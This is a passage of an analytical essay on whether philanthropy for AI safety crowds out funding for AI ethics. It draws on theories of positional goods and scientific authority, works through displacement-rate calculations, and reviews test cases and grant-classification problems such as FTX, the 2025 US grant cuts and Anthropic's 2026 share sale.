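On a third view, AI safety and AI ethics have separate funders, so alarm about extinction neither takes much money from AI ethics nor brings it any. The two fields compete instead over who counts as the authority on AI's dangers, which would explain why people in them can resent each other even while both fields grow.

Suppose a donor who ranks causes by expected value gives $5 million to a group that tests whether models deceive their users. Without that group, the donor would probably have funded pandemic prevention rather than audits of hiring software, so the gift takes almost no money from AI ethics. But the group can now afford a policy director. If a Senate committee has room for one more witness on AI, it may invite her instead of someone who audits hiring software.

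Nobody seems to have published this view in full, so it has to be reconstructed. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh come closest. They suggest that the two communities may have fundamentally different funding sources, and they describe "boundary work by which communities police legitimacy", but they leave the study of institutions and incentives to sociologists. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, describes AI safety's small circle of wealthy donors and its quarrels with AI ethics. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues, explains how people in AI safety built a community with influence over companies and governments, but it doesn't cover AI ethics in depth.

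None of these authors claims that the fields never take money from each other, and Campos and Schiff list contests over funding among the causes of resentment. The claim that the fields have separate funders is therefore an additional assumption, and the two could compete for standing even if they shared funders.

### Standing as a positional good

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*. Many philosophers now use it for goods whose value to their owner depends on how much others have, such as a degree that impresses employers less once every applicant has one. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, argues that Hirsch used the term in a more basic sense, for scarce goods whose supply can't increase much, at least without a loss of quality. Hirsch's examples include Old Master paintings, access to the seashore and leadership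 jobs. If three attractive jobs are open, the three best-qualified applicants get them, however good the fourth may be.

Standing fits both definitions. A prime minister has time for only a few advisers on AI, and the title of chief adviser means little if twenty people hold it. In *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of the same book, Hirsch argued that economic growth can never satisfy the desire for distinction and leadership positions.

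Hirsch also expected such competition to be wasteful. As more people pursue the same leadership jobs, they spend longer in education to get posts that once required less schooling. If AI safety and AI ethics groups both double their policy staff to win places at the same hearings, each side could end up with the same number of places as before.

But Tyssedal points out that competition for positional goods is only roughly zero-sum. A government can appoint a second adviser without making the first one's job worthless. More money also doesn't necessarily mean more rivalry. *Social Limits to Growth* suggested that status would matter more as societies became richer, but *Are there social limits to growth?*, a paper from Statistics Norway, argues that price effects could outweigh this tendency.

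The reaction to Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in 2023 might be an example of competition for standing. According to Campos and Schiff, some prominent people in AI ethics complained that Hinton had not reacted in the same way when Timnit Gebru lost her job there. Fast Company quoted one former employee's complaint in its headline: "I didn't see him show up."

Newspapers have room for only a few famous insiders who warn about AI, and Gebru had a claim to that role more than two years before Hinton. If the public remembers him as the person who gave the warning, she gets less credit for having done so earlier. But her supporters may just have thought that a famous colleague should have defended her. That complaint is about loyalty, and it would make sense even if neither of them had ever appeared in a newspaper.

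### Bourdieu and the contest over what the problem is

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu saw competition for authority as part of how science works. He called science a "field", a social space where people with unequal resources compete for the same prize. In *La spécificité du champ scientifique* (1975), he described that prize as a monopoly of scientific authority, which combines technical ability with social power.

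In *The Peculiar History of Scientific Reason*, Bourdieu (1991) argues that scientists compete for this prize with two kinds of resources. One is recognition from other scientists for solving problems they consider worth solving, and the other is authority conferred by an institution, such as a university chair. Each helps to win the other. A celebrated result can lead to a chair, which then makes colleagues take the professor's next result more seriously.

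Scientists also compete over which problems are real and important. An expert on a disease loses influence if doctors decide that the disease doesn't exist, even if all her measurements were correct.

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause set off a dispute of this kind. Its signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Gebru and other prominent AI ethics researchers severely criticised the letter's emphasis on extinction, although Gebru had set out to launch a "Slow AI" movement in 2022.

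On Bourdieu's account, the letter's signatories and its critics were competing to define the problem. If governments decide that the main danger is a system that escapes human control, researchers who have spent ten years measuring discrimination will seem poorly prepared to advise them. So will researchers who have spent ten years on theories of superintelligence, if governments decide that the main danger is discrimination.

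Bourdieu's theory fits research journals less well. He thought scientists' main audience was their own competitors, but most papers in AI safety and AI ethics don't address the other field. Roytburg and Miller found that researchers in each field collaborate mostly with their own side, with only fragile links between the two. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how many people worried about extinction also built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities.

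Both fields address the same ministers, journalists and donors. Bourdieu expected institutional authority to matter more in sciences that depend more on outsiders. In AI policy, then, a job at a government institute might bring more influence than the respect of other researchers.

### Deciding who counts as an expert

Outsiders who can't judge the research need another way to decide whom to believe. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) studied how scientists try to influence that decision. He uses "boundary-work" to mean describing science in a way that separates it from rival activities and justifies scientists' claims to authority or resources.

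One of Gieryn's examples is John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who campaigned for public support of science when British scientists had few jobs. Tyndall stressed science's useful, observable facts when distinguishing it from religion, and its pure theory when distinguishing it from engineering. Both descriptions were true, but he chose between them according to which rival he was facing.

Gieryn identified three purposes for boundary-work: to expand into a rival's territory, to keep rivals out of one's own, and to protect a profession from outside control. A dispute in nineteenth-century Edinburgh illustrates the second. The phrenologist George Combe claimed to read people's characters from the shapes of their skulls and argued that anyone could check his findings. The city's anatomists replied that only specialists could judge scientific claims. Combe failed to get a university chair,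 the use of a school's lecture halls, or a phrenology section in the national scientific association. Scientists later adopted some phrenological ideas without admitting Combe to their profession.

In a public debate in June 2023 about whether AI threatens human existence, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell dismissed the threat as "just science fiction". Häggström, who counts Mitchell among AI ethicists, has noticed that speakers from that field often begin talks by ruling out such scenarios. He suspects the habit began as a way to appear rational and grounded.

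Scientists have to answer a bad forecast, but they can ignore one they regard as science fiction. Mitchell's opponents were Bengio and Max Tegmark, an MIT professor. It would have been hard to portray either of them as an amateur, so it was easier to portray their subject as outside science.

People in AI safety draw boundaries too. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe attempts to dismiss AI ethics as the work of people who deny what AI can do, or as "non-technical" and irrelevant to humanity's long-term future. The name "safety" can also keep people out. According to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), many safety researchers would probably agree that their field covers any research to reduce harm from AI, yet people often treat some of that research as marginal or as not safety research at all. If a government's "AI safety" institute adopts the narrower usage, it may not interview specialists in discrimination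 for jobs.

### What a large grant buys

Money can affect this competition even when neither field loses funding to the other, partly because a large grant signals that a subject matters. Campos and Schiff explain that the early donors to AI safety had to choose people without the usual signs of credibility, because universities had no established courses or degrees in it. In such a field, a grant can itself become a credential. A minister who can't assess a paper on deceptive models can still see that a major foundation chose to fund its authors.

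Grants also pay for the people and organisations that later give advice. In AI safety, grants have funded fellowships, internships, conferences, academic research and new institutes. One programme, SERI MATS, paired newcomers with experienced mentors for six months.

To show where such support can lead, Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group on superintelligence, follows online forums about AI and takes a job building language models. The student later realises that the community that influenced these choices is also shaping how companies, universities, journalists and policymakers think about AI. The researchers studied four of the community's activities: forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that its members now work in so many companies, universities and policy organisations that the community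 will continue to influence debates about AI.

A former fellow might, for instance, become the official who chooses the guests for a government meeting on AI. She would naturally invite the experts she knows. An AI ethics group could then be left out because of a grant made five years earlier by a foundation that had never considered funding the group.

A movement can also keep its influence after losing funding. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, put large sums into effective altruism and longtermist causes through a fund that closed when his exchange went bankrupt. Ahmed and colleagues found the community "still going strong" afterwards. Campos and Schiff, however, see the scandal as a warning against depending on a few rich donors, whose disgrace can damage the causes they support.

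Standing can also come from sources other than large donors. Campos and Schiff credit AI ethics with unusual success in winning policymakers' attention, and note that government strategies for AI very often include long sections on ethics. AI ethics researchers also had university posts and academic conferences. If standing depended only on philanthropic money, AI ethics should have had much less influence on those strategies.

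### Rivalry without a status motive

The main objection to the view that AI safety and AI ethics compete for status is that people who disagree about facts or values also fight over authority, so their fighting doesn't show that they want status. Two doctors who disagree about whether a patient needs surgery will each want the family to listen to them, even if neither cares about prestige, because each thinks the other's advice could kill the patient.

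Someone who expects AI to kill everyone will naturally want ministers to hear from people who take that danger seriously, while Meredith Whittaker, who has called it "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", will want ministers to spend their time on something else. Häggström treats whether the danger is real as central to the dispute. He accepts that if it isn't real, there is a strong case for moving resources to other problems.

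The history of the split also supports the objection. Campos and Schiff, drawing on earlier work by Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone, trace the split to a disagreement about which harms mattered most. In their account, quarrels over attention, funding and support then deepened that disagreement, so competition for standing made the split worse but didn't start it.

Guesses about motives don't help much. Häggström suggests that some AI ethicists dismiss the risk of extinction because they have joked too often about science fiction. He also suggests that they see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups, which makes it hard to account for a disaster that would kill everyone. He calls these ideas speculative, and they depend on his impression that his opponents rarely offer good arguments. A critic of AI safety could just as easily say that its researchers believe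 in the risk because it brings them grants and invitations.

The objection defeats the accusation of vanity, but the best reply is that competition for standing doesn't require a status motive. Tyssedal notes that people will compete for a good in fixed supply even if they don't care about status. The doctors compete for the family's trust although both want only to save the patient. In the same way, two researchers can compete for a committee's last seat because each wants to prevent harm.

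Gieryn and Bourdieu also avoid that accusation. Gieryn thought that explaining everything scientists say about science by their professional interests would make them implausibly cynical and the public implausibly gullible. But he also thought it a mistake to forget that scientists struggle for authority and resources. Bourdieu argued that people often make choices that suit their prospects without calculating, and may experience a good career move as a conversion. A student who turns to AI safety just as its jobs multiply could be completely sincere. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) similarly treats money and competitiveness as contributing to the divide between the fields, but not as the whole explanation.

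If every serious disagreement about AI's dangers is also a contest for authority, as this reply holds, then we can't learn how much standing matters from the fact that people quarrel. Better evidence would come from people who agree about what to do and still fight over who gets the credit. The dispute over the pause letter comes close, since Gebru also wanted AI to slow down. But the proposed pause applied only to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 and would have left every existing system running, so anyone concerned about present harms had good reason to find it inadequate.

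## What each view predicts about the numbers

The three views disagree about how much AI ethics loses when AI safety receives an extra dollar. This displacement rate is the fall in AI ethics money, compared with what the field would otherwise have received, divided by the rise in AI safety money:

*displacement rate = (ethics money without the safety rise − actual ethics money) ÷ rise in safety money*

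If the two fields share a fixed pool, the displacement rate is 1, because every extra dollar for safety comes out of ethics. If they have separate pools, the rate is 0. If concern about catastrophe also brings money to ethics, the rate is negative. At −0.2, for example, ethics gains 20 cents for each extra dollar for safety. In the tornado study, Deryugina and Marx's limit on losses to other charities is equivalent to a rate of 0.16.

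The view that the fields have separate funders but compete for standing predicts a rate of about 0 for money. It also predicts that invitations, appointments and press quotations will shift from one field to the other even when grants do not. A rate of 0 can't confirm the view by itself, because the rate would be the same if people in the two fields merely disagreed about which risks matter.

### A worked example

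Suppose that annual giving to AI safety rises from $10 million to $40 million over a few years, while giving to AI ethics rises from $20 million to $30 million. Ethics funding has grown by half, but its share of the combined total has fallen from 67 percent to 43 percent. People who believe the distraction claim can cite the falling share, and people who reject it can cite the growth. Neither figure shows whether safety funding reduced ethics funding, because that depends on what ethics would have received if safety had stayed at $10 million.

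| Ethics money if safety had stayed at $10 million | Effect on ethics | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|
| $60 million | Lost $30 million | 1 |
| $45 million | Lost $15 million | 0.5 |
| $30 million | None | 0 |
| $24 million | Gained $6 million | −0.2 |

All four rows are consistent with the same funding figures. If ethics would have reached $45 million without the rise in safety money, it received $15 million less because of that rise. Safety gained $30 million, so the displacement rate is 0.5, even though both fields grew. In the top row, the two fields together would have received $70 million with or without the rise in safety money. A pool that is fixed in this sense can still grow over time, but not in response to the alarm about catastrophe.

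Researchers who study foreign aid have had the same argument about HIV. As aid for HIV rose sharply, critics complained that it was taking money from other health programmes. *‘Show me the money’* (Carroll, Ruzgar and colleagues, 2024) traces American health aid from 1995 to 2019. The share for strengthening health systems in general, rather than fighting particular diseases, fell from 42 percent to between 3 and 12 percent in the years after 2007. The dollar amount showed no significant trend, but its share shrank as total health aid roughly quadrupled, mainly because of HIV. HIV aid may still have displaced other aid, since health systems might have received some of the new money if less had gone to HIV.

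In *Has HIV/AIDS displaced other health funding priorities?*, Lordan, Tang and Carmignani tried to estimate what other programmes would otherwise have received. They measured losses in dollars because a rise in HIV's share of funding must lower some other share, even if no programme loses money. Their data covered aid to developing countries from 1991 to 2007, and they allowed for lasting differences between countries, changes in national income and worldwide trends.

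When HIV aid to a country rose by 1 percent, aid for its general health sector fell by 0.09 percent. Aid for malaria fell a year later, but aid for tuberculosis did not. People with HIV are much more likely to develop active tuberculosis, so donors had a reason to fund both. Similarly, AI safety and AI ethics might not compete for money where one audit or incident-reporting office serves both, but they might compete elsewhere.

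The figure of 0.09 compares percentages, so it is not a displacement rate. If HIV programmes in a country receive $100 million and its health sector receives $50 million, an extra $1 million for HIV costs the health sector $45,000, a displacement rate of 0.045. Yildirim and colleagues also compared percentages. In the 2021 version of their study, the percentage fall in political donations after foreign disasters was 0.26 times the percentage rise in Red Cross donations. For the reverse effect, which they studied using political advertising that encouraged people to give to campaigns, the ratio was only 0.08. Displacement may therefore be stronger in one direction, and growth in AI safety could reduce support for AI ethics more than growth in AI ethics would reduce support for AI safety.

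### Where the pool ends

The displacement rate also depends on whose losses we count. Suppose that $15 million of safety's extra $30 million in the example came from AI ethics, $6 million from other work on governing AI (such as limits on its use in war), and $9 million from pandemic prevention.

| Pool | Loss to everyone else in it | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety and AI ethics | $15 million | 0.5 |
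| All AI governance | $21 million | 0.7 |
| All philanthropy | $30 million | 1 |

Total philanthropy is fixed in this example, but AI ethics bears only half the loss. If all $30 million had come from pandemic prevention, the total would still be fixed and AI ethics would have lost nothing. We therefore can't learn much about the distraction claim from evidence that donors have limited budgets until we know what they would otherwise have funded.

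American disease campaigns show how much the boundary can matter. In the 1980s and 1990s, critics feared that campaigns for different diseases would take federal research money from each other. In *Budget Battles*, Best (2019) finds that this rarely happened, and that the campaigns did best when the budget of the National Institutes of Health was growing. But medical research as a whole also competed with other federal spending, and it won out over programmes that redistributed income, whose losses would not appear in a count of research grants alone.

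Competition may also increase when money is short. In 2013 the journalist Virginia Hughes reported in *Nature Medicine* that disease advocacy was turning into a zero-sum game as research budgets shrank. A low displacement rate measured while giving to AI is booming might rise in a downturn.

In the HIV study, the funding pools seem to have been quite small. More HIV aid to one country reduced some other health aid to that country, but Lordan and colleagues found no effect on health aid to other countries. A foundation's technology programme could be a similarly small pool, even if the displacement rate across all funders is close to 0.

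### How trends mislead

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 could have caused a rise in both fields afterward, so such a rise isn't clear evidence for a growing pool. The HIV researchers could remove worldwide trends by comparing many countries in the same year. But AI safety and AI ethics are only two fields, so a single comparison of their totals can't separate the effect of one on the other from the effect of ChatGPT on both.

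Displacement may also be slow to appear, because funders tend to honour multi-year grants. In the HIV study, a 1 percent rise in malaria aid one year was followed by rises of 0.43 percent the next year and 0.20 percent the year after, so earlier decisions continued to affect budgets.

Relabelling can make displacement appear in the figures when none has happened. Suppose a team with a budget of $5 million tests language models for both prejudice and deception. If it changes its label from ethics to safety, recorded ethics funding falls by $5 million and recorded safety funding rises by the same amount. The displacement rate appears to be 1, although the team's staff, work and money haven't changed. Changes in categories can also distort official statistics. The aid database that Carroll and colleagues used had no category for non-communicable diseases before 2018, so a donor who paid for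 cancer care in 2010 would have had to record it as something else.

Total ethics funding can rise even when existing funders cut their grants. The rise from $20 million to $30 million might consist of a cut from $20 million to $15 million by the old funders and $15 million from an arts foundation worried about copyright. If the old funders cut their grants to pay for safety and the arts foundation would have given anyway, ethics has lost $5 million, a displacement rate of about 0.17. If the arts foundation gave because of the alarm about extinction, its money counts as a benefit of that alarm, and ethics has gained $10 million overall.

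### Testing with sudden changes

A sudden change in one field's money is a better test for competition than a trend, if the cause is unrelated to the other field. In research on charitable giving, tornadoes meet that condition, and donors in other states provide a comparison. Deryugina and Marx point out that studies of overseas disasters lack one, because the whole donor country hears the appeal at once.

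Yildirim and colleagues also confirmed that donations had not already begun to change in the weeks before a disaster, and that disasters had almost no effect on spending they should not affect, such as groceries and lottery tickets. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be to compare ethics groups whose funders also support safety with those whose funders don't. If the two sets had similar budgets and growth before the change, a gap that opened afterwards would be good evidence of displacement.

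### The collapse of FTX

FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Its charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, had awarded $160 million by 1 September (Kahn, 2022, *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*). That sum covered many causes, including $10 million for vaccine research, so AI safety lost less than the headlines suggested. The collapse also affected money that researchers already had. The American Bankruptcy Institute relayed a Reuters report that some researchers were trying to repay grants before anyone could order them to.

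The fixed-pool view predicts that safety groups that lost Bankman-Fried's funding would apply to the remaining funders, and that funders who support both fields would rescue them at the expense of ethics. It does not predict a gain for ethics, because his money disappeared instead of returning to a budget that ethics groups could draw on.

This makes the total misleading. Suppose safety loses $20 million from FTX and recovers $4 million from funders who cut their ethics grants by the same amount. Among those funders, the displacement rate is 1. Across both fields, safety is down by $16 million and ethics by $4 million, which gives a rate of −0.25 and wrongly suggests that safety funding increases ethics funding. Detecting the displacement would require records from individual funders.

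The growing-pool view predicts slower growth in ethics money even at foundations that never funded safety, because safety groups would have less to spend on drawing attention to AI's dangers. If the fields have separate funders, the bankruptcy should not affect ethics money at all. Ethics researchers might still receive more invitations and press calls, since the fraud embarrassed a movement closely tied to AI safety. ChatGPT came out less than three weeks after the bankruptcy, which makes all of these predictions harder to test.

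### The American grant terminations of 2025

In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled selected research grants. Biomedical research lost the most, according to an article listed by Harvard Kennedy School, but the cancellations could also help test the reverse displacement rate if AI ethics lost more than AI safety. The fixed-pool view predicts that an agency with money left over would spend some of it on safety. The growing-pool view predicts that safety would suffer too, because fewer researchers would document the failures that make people worry about AI. The separate-pools view predicts that safety money would not change. If the fields compete for standing, safety researchers should take over some of the advisory roles that ethics researchers lose.

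Politicians chose which grants to cancel, so the cancellations are a weaker test than a tornado. A government that dislikes research on discrimination may also have strong opinions about AI safety, and a later change in safety funding could reflect those opinions rather than the money the cancellations released. There may also be no money to reassign, since the administration proposed cutting the next year's budget of the National Institutes of Health by 43 percent, and an agency can't reassign savings it has to return.

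### The Anthropic share sale

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after a sale that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Four days later, *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes 2026) put the company's new charitable fund at about $74 billion. One percent of that would exceed the $500 million that Humanity AI plans to spend over five years. Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in shares, which the company will match with more. The seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the sale price, but the promise is not binding.

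If much of this money goes to AI safety, the fixed-pool view predicts that other donors will withdraw from AI. Total giving would then rise by much less than the windfall, and ethics groups would end up with less money. The growing-pool view predicts more money for ethics from donors with no connection to Anthropic. Gifts to ethics from Anthropic's own employees would be weaker evidence for this view, because they could reflect the employees' new wealth. If safety and ethics have separate funders, ethics grants should continue much as before, while safety groups hire more policy staff and win more places at hearings.

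Nobody yet knows how much AI safety will get. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, found that charities for global health and animal welfare were also preparing for a share of the money. Most of it isn't available yet, because many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November 2027. Anthropic has announced no timetable for its fund. Employees can also put shares into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts with no annual payout requirement, so some gifts may take years to reach a working charity.

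The sale, unlike the FTX collapse, was expected, and some funders acted before it. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) raised its commitment to GiveWell, which funds global health programmes, to $1 billion because it expected much more money for such work. Ethics funders may also have adjusted their plans early, so a fair comparison has to start well before November 2026.

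## Why the money is hard to tell apart

All of these tests need figures for what each field received, and even the giving of Coefficient Giving, the largest and best-documented funder of AI safety, is hard to measure. Coefficient reported in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated guide to the field's donors, puts the year's total at $409 million. It uses Coefficient's public grants database, and adds $324 million from a fund for transformative AI to $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks. Counting only the larger fund would make the total a fifth lower.

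Differences in scope can matter much more. In October 2024, *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* counted $28 million in technical safety grants that year from Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, judging mostly by the grants' names. Coefficient now reports $168 million for 2024. The larger figure covers the whole year and includes work on security, and the grants database was probably missing some grants in October.

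### Grants that serve several aims

Some money has several purposes from the start. Ten foundations pledged $200 million in 2023 to limit AI's harm to civil, human and workers' rights and to national and international security, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *10 Foundations Pool $200 Million for Efforts to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They also wanted to promote the use of AI in health, climate and education, which belongs to neither AI safety nor AI ethics.

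In other cases the purpose is narrow but the results are useful to both fields. In 2025 Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that funds academic research, gave $10 million to 27 projects in what it called AI safety science. It now calls this work "Science of Trustworthy AI", and one of its 2026 calls was for research on interpretability, the study of how models work inside. A search for "safety" would miss the renamed programme. Money for independent audits is also hard to assign to one field, since Campos and Schiff list audits among the concerns that the two communities share.

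General support is even harder to divide, because the recipient decides how to spend it. The MacArthur Foundation has given general operating support to the Partnership on AI, which brings together companies, universities and civil society groups and runs several programmes. Unless the Partnership publishes its spending by programme, outsiders cannot tell how much of the award paid for work on fairness and how much for the safety of advanced models.

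Budgets for "responsible AI" may also include ordinary compliance, such as lawyers who check a product against existing law. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 to Student Defense for practical guidance to colleges and other institutions that are adopting AI. Some of that guidance may protect students from unfair decisions, and some may just help administrators follow the rules.

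### Three ways to classify a grant

We can classify a grant by the funder's stated purpose, the recipient or the content of the work. In practice, the stated purpose is often the programme under which the funder files the grant. Four grants show how much the choice of method matters.

In January 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University* lists the grant under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", so by purpose it counts as AI safety funding. But CSET advises governments on technology and national security. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* describes a smaller grant to CSET and mentions military uses of AI, the future of work and competition between countries. Some of CSET's work concerns AI safety, though. A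 2019 Hewlett grant paid for a cybersecurity programme whose topics included the risk of accidents.

The next grant is from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gives mainly to reduce the risk of extinction. In 2025 his Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $170,000 for Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell University, all of it through a "Fairness Track" with its own evaluators. The fund's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) describes making AI serve fairness and freedom as a moral imperative "in its own right" and also as a "stepping-stone to mitigating future risks to humanity". The grant's purpose is therefore mixed, but its recipient and the work it funds belong to AI ethics.

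Conversely, the Packard Foundation gave $150,000 in 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring leading scientists together to work on reducing risks from AI. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists the grant under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance". A year earlier, Packard had filed $300,000 for the same dialogues under "Special Initiatives", where a search by programme would probably have missed it.

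Some grants are easy to classify. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*, the foundation gave $800,000 in 2025 to the institute, known as DAIR, which Timnit Gebru founded. Any rule for sorting grants would count this one as AI ethics.

| Grant | Funder's purpose | Recipient | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, $55 million | Safety | Neither | Partly safety |
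| Cornell lab, $170,000 | Mixed | Ethics | Ethics |
| AI safety dialogues, $150,000 | Ethics | Safety | Safety |
| DAIR, $800,000 | Ethics | Ethics | Ethics |
| Safety total | $55.0–55.2 million | $0.15 million | $0.15–55.15 million |
| Ethics total | $0.95–1.12 million | $0.97 million | $0.97 million |

The safety total depends almost entirely on how much of the CSET grant is counted. If reviewers read CSET's reports and decided that a fifth of the work served AI safety, they would count $11 million of the grant. The ethics total hardly changes, but only because the Packard and Cornell grants happen to be about the same size, and one enters the total when the other leaves it.

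Classifying funding by recipient is quick, but it works badly for universities. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* reports that the Knight Foundation promised $30 million for an ethical technology institute at Georgetown. A list that gives only the university's name would group that institute with CSET, which is also at Georgetown.

The best rule depends on the question. For the distraction claim, the funder's purpose is usually the most useful, because it shows which budget the money came from and so what else it might have paid for. To find out how much research on bias gets done, we would have to look at the content of the work, which takes far longer and requires more judgement.

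### Fairness money in one funding round

Tallinn's 2025 round shows that it can be easier to separate AI from other causes than to separate AI ethics from AI safety. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) used the websites of 89 recipients to identify what they worked on. Of the about $34 million recommended in the round, $28.2 million was for groups that clearly worked mainly on AI. Adding every group that did some work on AI raised the total to $30.6 million, only 9 percent more.

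Fairness is much harder to measure. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* gives figures that support three different totals:

| What counts as fairness money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Money recommended by the Fairness Track's evaluators | $1.8 million |
| Money for applications aimed at fairness but not freedom | $3.6 million |
| Money for all applications aimed at fairness | $14.3 million |

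The largest total is eight times the smallest. Applicants chose whether to flag their proposals for the fairness evaluators, and they had a reason to if flagging might improve their chances.

Even the smallest total is not all AI ethics. The Fairness Track's largest recommendation, $318,000, was for the Centre for the Governance of AI, which works largely on risks from advanced AI. The safety research group FAR.AI got $170,000 from the track, the same as the Cornell lab. Two of the track's three evaluators were Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, whose study of the divide found little engagement between the fields.

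### Pledges and payments

A pledge can be many times larger than the amount paid out so far. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in the company, has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and "AI resilience". Newsday reported that the foundation had not said how quickly it would give the money away. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, its chair, Taylor (2026), expected it to invest at least $1 billion across all its programmes over the following year. Manifund collected later figures.

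| OpenAI Foundation | Amount |
|---|---|
| Commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience | $25 billion |
| Expected investment in all programmes over a year, as of March 2026 | At least $1 billion |
| Approved grant agreements in all programmes, as of September 2026 | Over $750 million |
| Grants paid in all programmes, as of September 2026 | Nearly $200 million |
| AI resilience grants in preparation, as of June 2026 | Over $130 million |

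Only the last row is specific to AI resilience, and by 1 November the foundation had not published a list of those grants. A $25 billion figure for AI safety funding would therefore include medical research and money that nobody has received.

Humanity AI's $500 million pledge needs similar care. By May 2026 its pooled fund had awarded $8 million to 12 organisations and set aside $10 million for the open call that followed. Members also make grants from their own budgets, so their total spending may be higher. MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People*, for example, announced $10 million of "aligned grantmaking". If that money is part of MacArthur's contribution to the pledge, adding it to the $500 million counts it twice.

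Some pledges may never be paid, and others are conditional. The Navigation Fund once announced that it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety, but Manifund thinks this never happened, and the figure no longer appears on the fund's website. About $9.7 million of the 2025 recommendations from Tallinn's fund were promises to match other donors' gifts, so recipients would get that money only if they raised more elsewhere.

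Multi-year grants also distort yearly totals. CSET's first grant was $55 million over five years, or $11 million a year, and Open Philanthropy later added $38.9 million over three years. A database that uses award dates puts all of the $55 million in 2019, so AI safety funding would appear to jump that year and fall the next, even if CSET spent the same amount in both. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in the whole of 2025, but some of its large recent grants cover two or three years.

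### Double counting and hidden donors

Many organisations in AI safety both receive and make grants. In 2025 Coefficient gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that has since made more than 1,200 small grants. Adding Coefficient's grants to BlueDot's may count some of the same dollars twice. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists both CSET and Coefficient among FAR.AI's supporters. A dollar could therefore be counted three times, as part of Coefficient's grant to CSET, CSET's grant to FAR.AI, and FAR.AI's total.

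Pooled funds can also hide how much each backer gave. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has more than £27 million from backers that include Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, but it has not published their individual shares. Not all of this money is philanthropy, and outsiders can't tell how much of it is.

Anonymous donors also make the distraction claim harder to test. When Lightcone Commons, a new fund for AI safety, announced its tentative first donors in July 2026, two who together offered more than $5 million were anonymous, so we can't find out whether they used to give to AI ethics.

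### Better records for AI safety

A few large funders provide much of the money for AI safety, and several of them publish their grants. Manifund has combined their records with tax filings and other sources in a database called Trace, which by November 2026 covered $3.5 billion in AI safety funding from more than 800 funders. Trace is useful, but Manifund (2026) warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels and that some totals are "best guesses". Trace lists an estimated $47 million in giving for one fund but itemises only 9 percent of it.

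The official databases have gaps too. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new research group called Resolution, was still missing from its database more than three months after the announcement date Manifund gives. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants until it closed in 2026, gave $35.5 million, but its public database omits about $4.9 million of that.

Small changes in method can change an estimate a lot when records are missing. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimated about $350 million for 2026 for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors. It doubled the first-half increase in a running total on Longview's website, which had risen from $89 million to $266 million. The November edition uses $200 million, a target from hiring materials that Longview has since removed.

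AI ethics doesn't seem to have a comparable database. Its money comes from many foundations, which often file it under democracy, justice or journalism. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Our Grants* lists $300,000 under "Journalism & Media" for the Poynter Institute to train teenage creators and help newsrooms adopt ethical standards for AI. The Kavli Foundation gave $1.5 million to each of two centres for the ethics of science, where AI is one priority among several. A search limited to headings such as democracy or technology would miss the Poynter grant, and a search for "AI ethics" could miss the Kavli centres.

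Headline totals have the opposite fault. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Redefining AI Innovation With Social Purpose* (2024) announced $73.5 million for "AI for Humanity". But McGovern also funds charities that use AI in their own work, such as the International Rescue Committee, which received $600,000 to expand AI-powered support for people in crises. Campos and Schiff distinguish between AI as a tool for charities and AI as a problem for them to work on. Much of the money foundations announce for AI covers both, so an ethics total could be far too low or far too high depending on how someone compiled it.

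### What funders mean by "safety"

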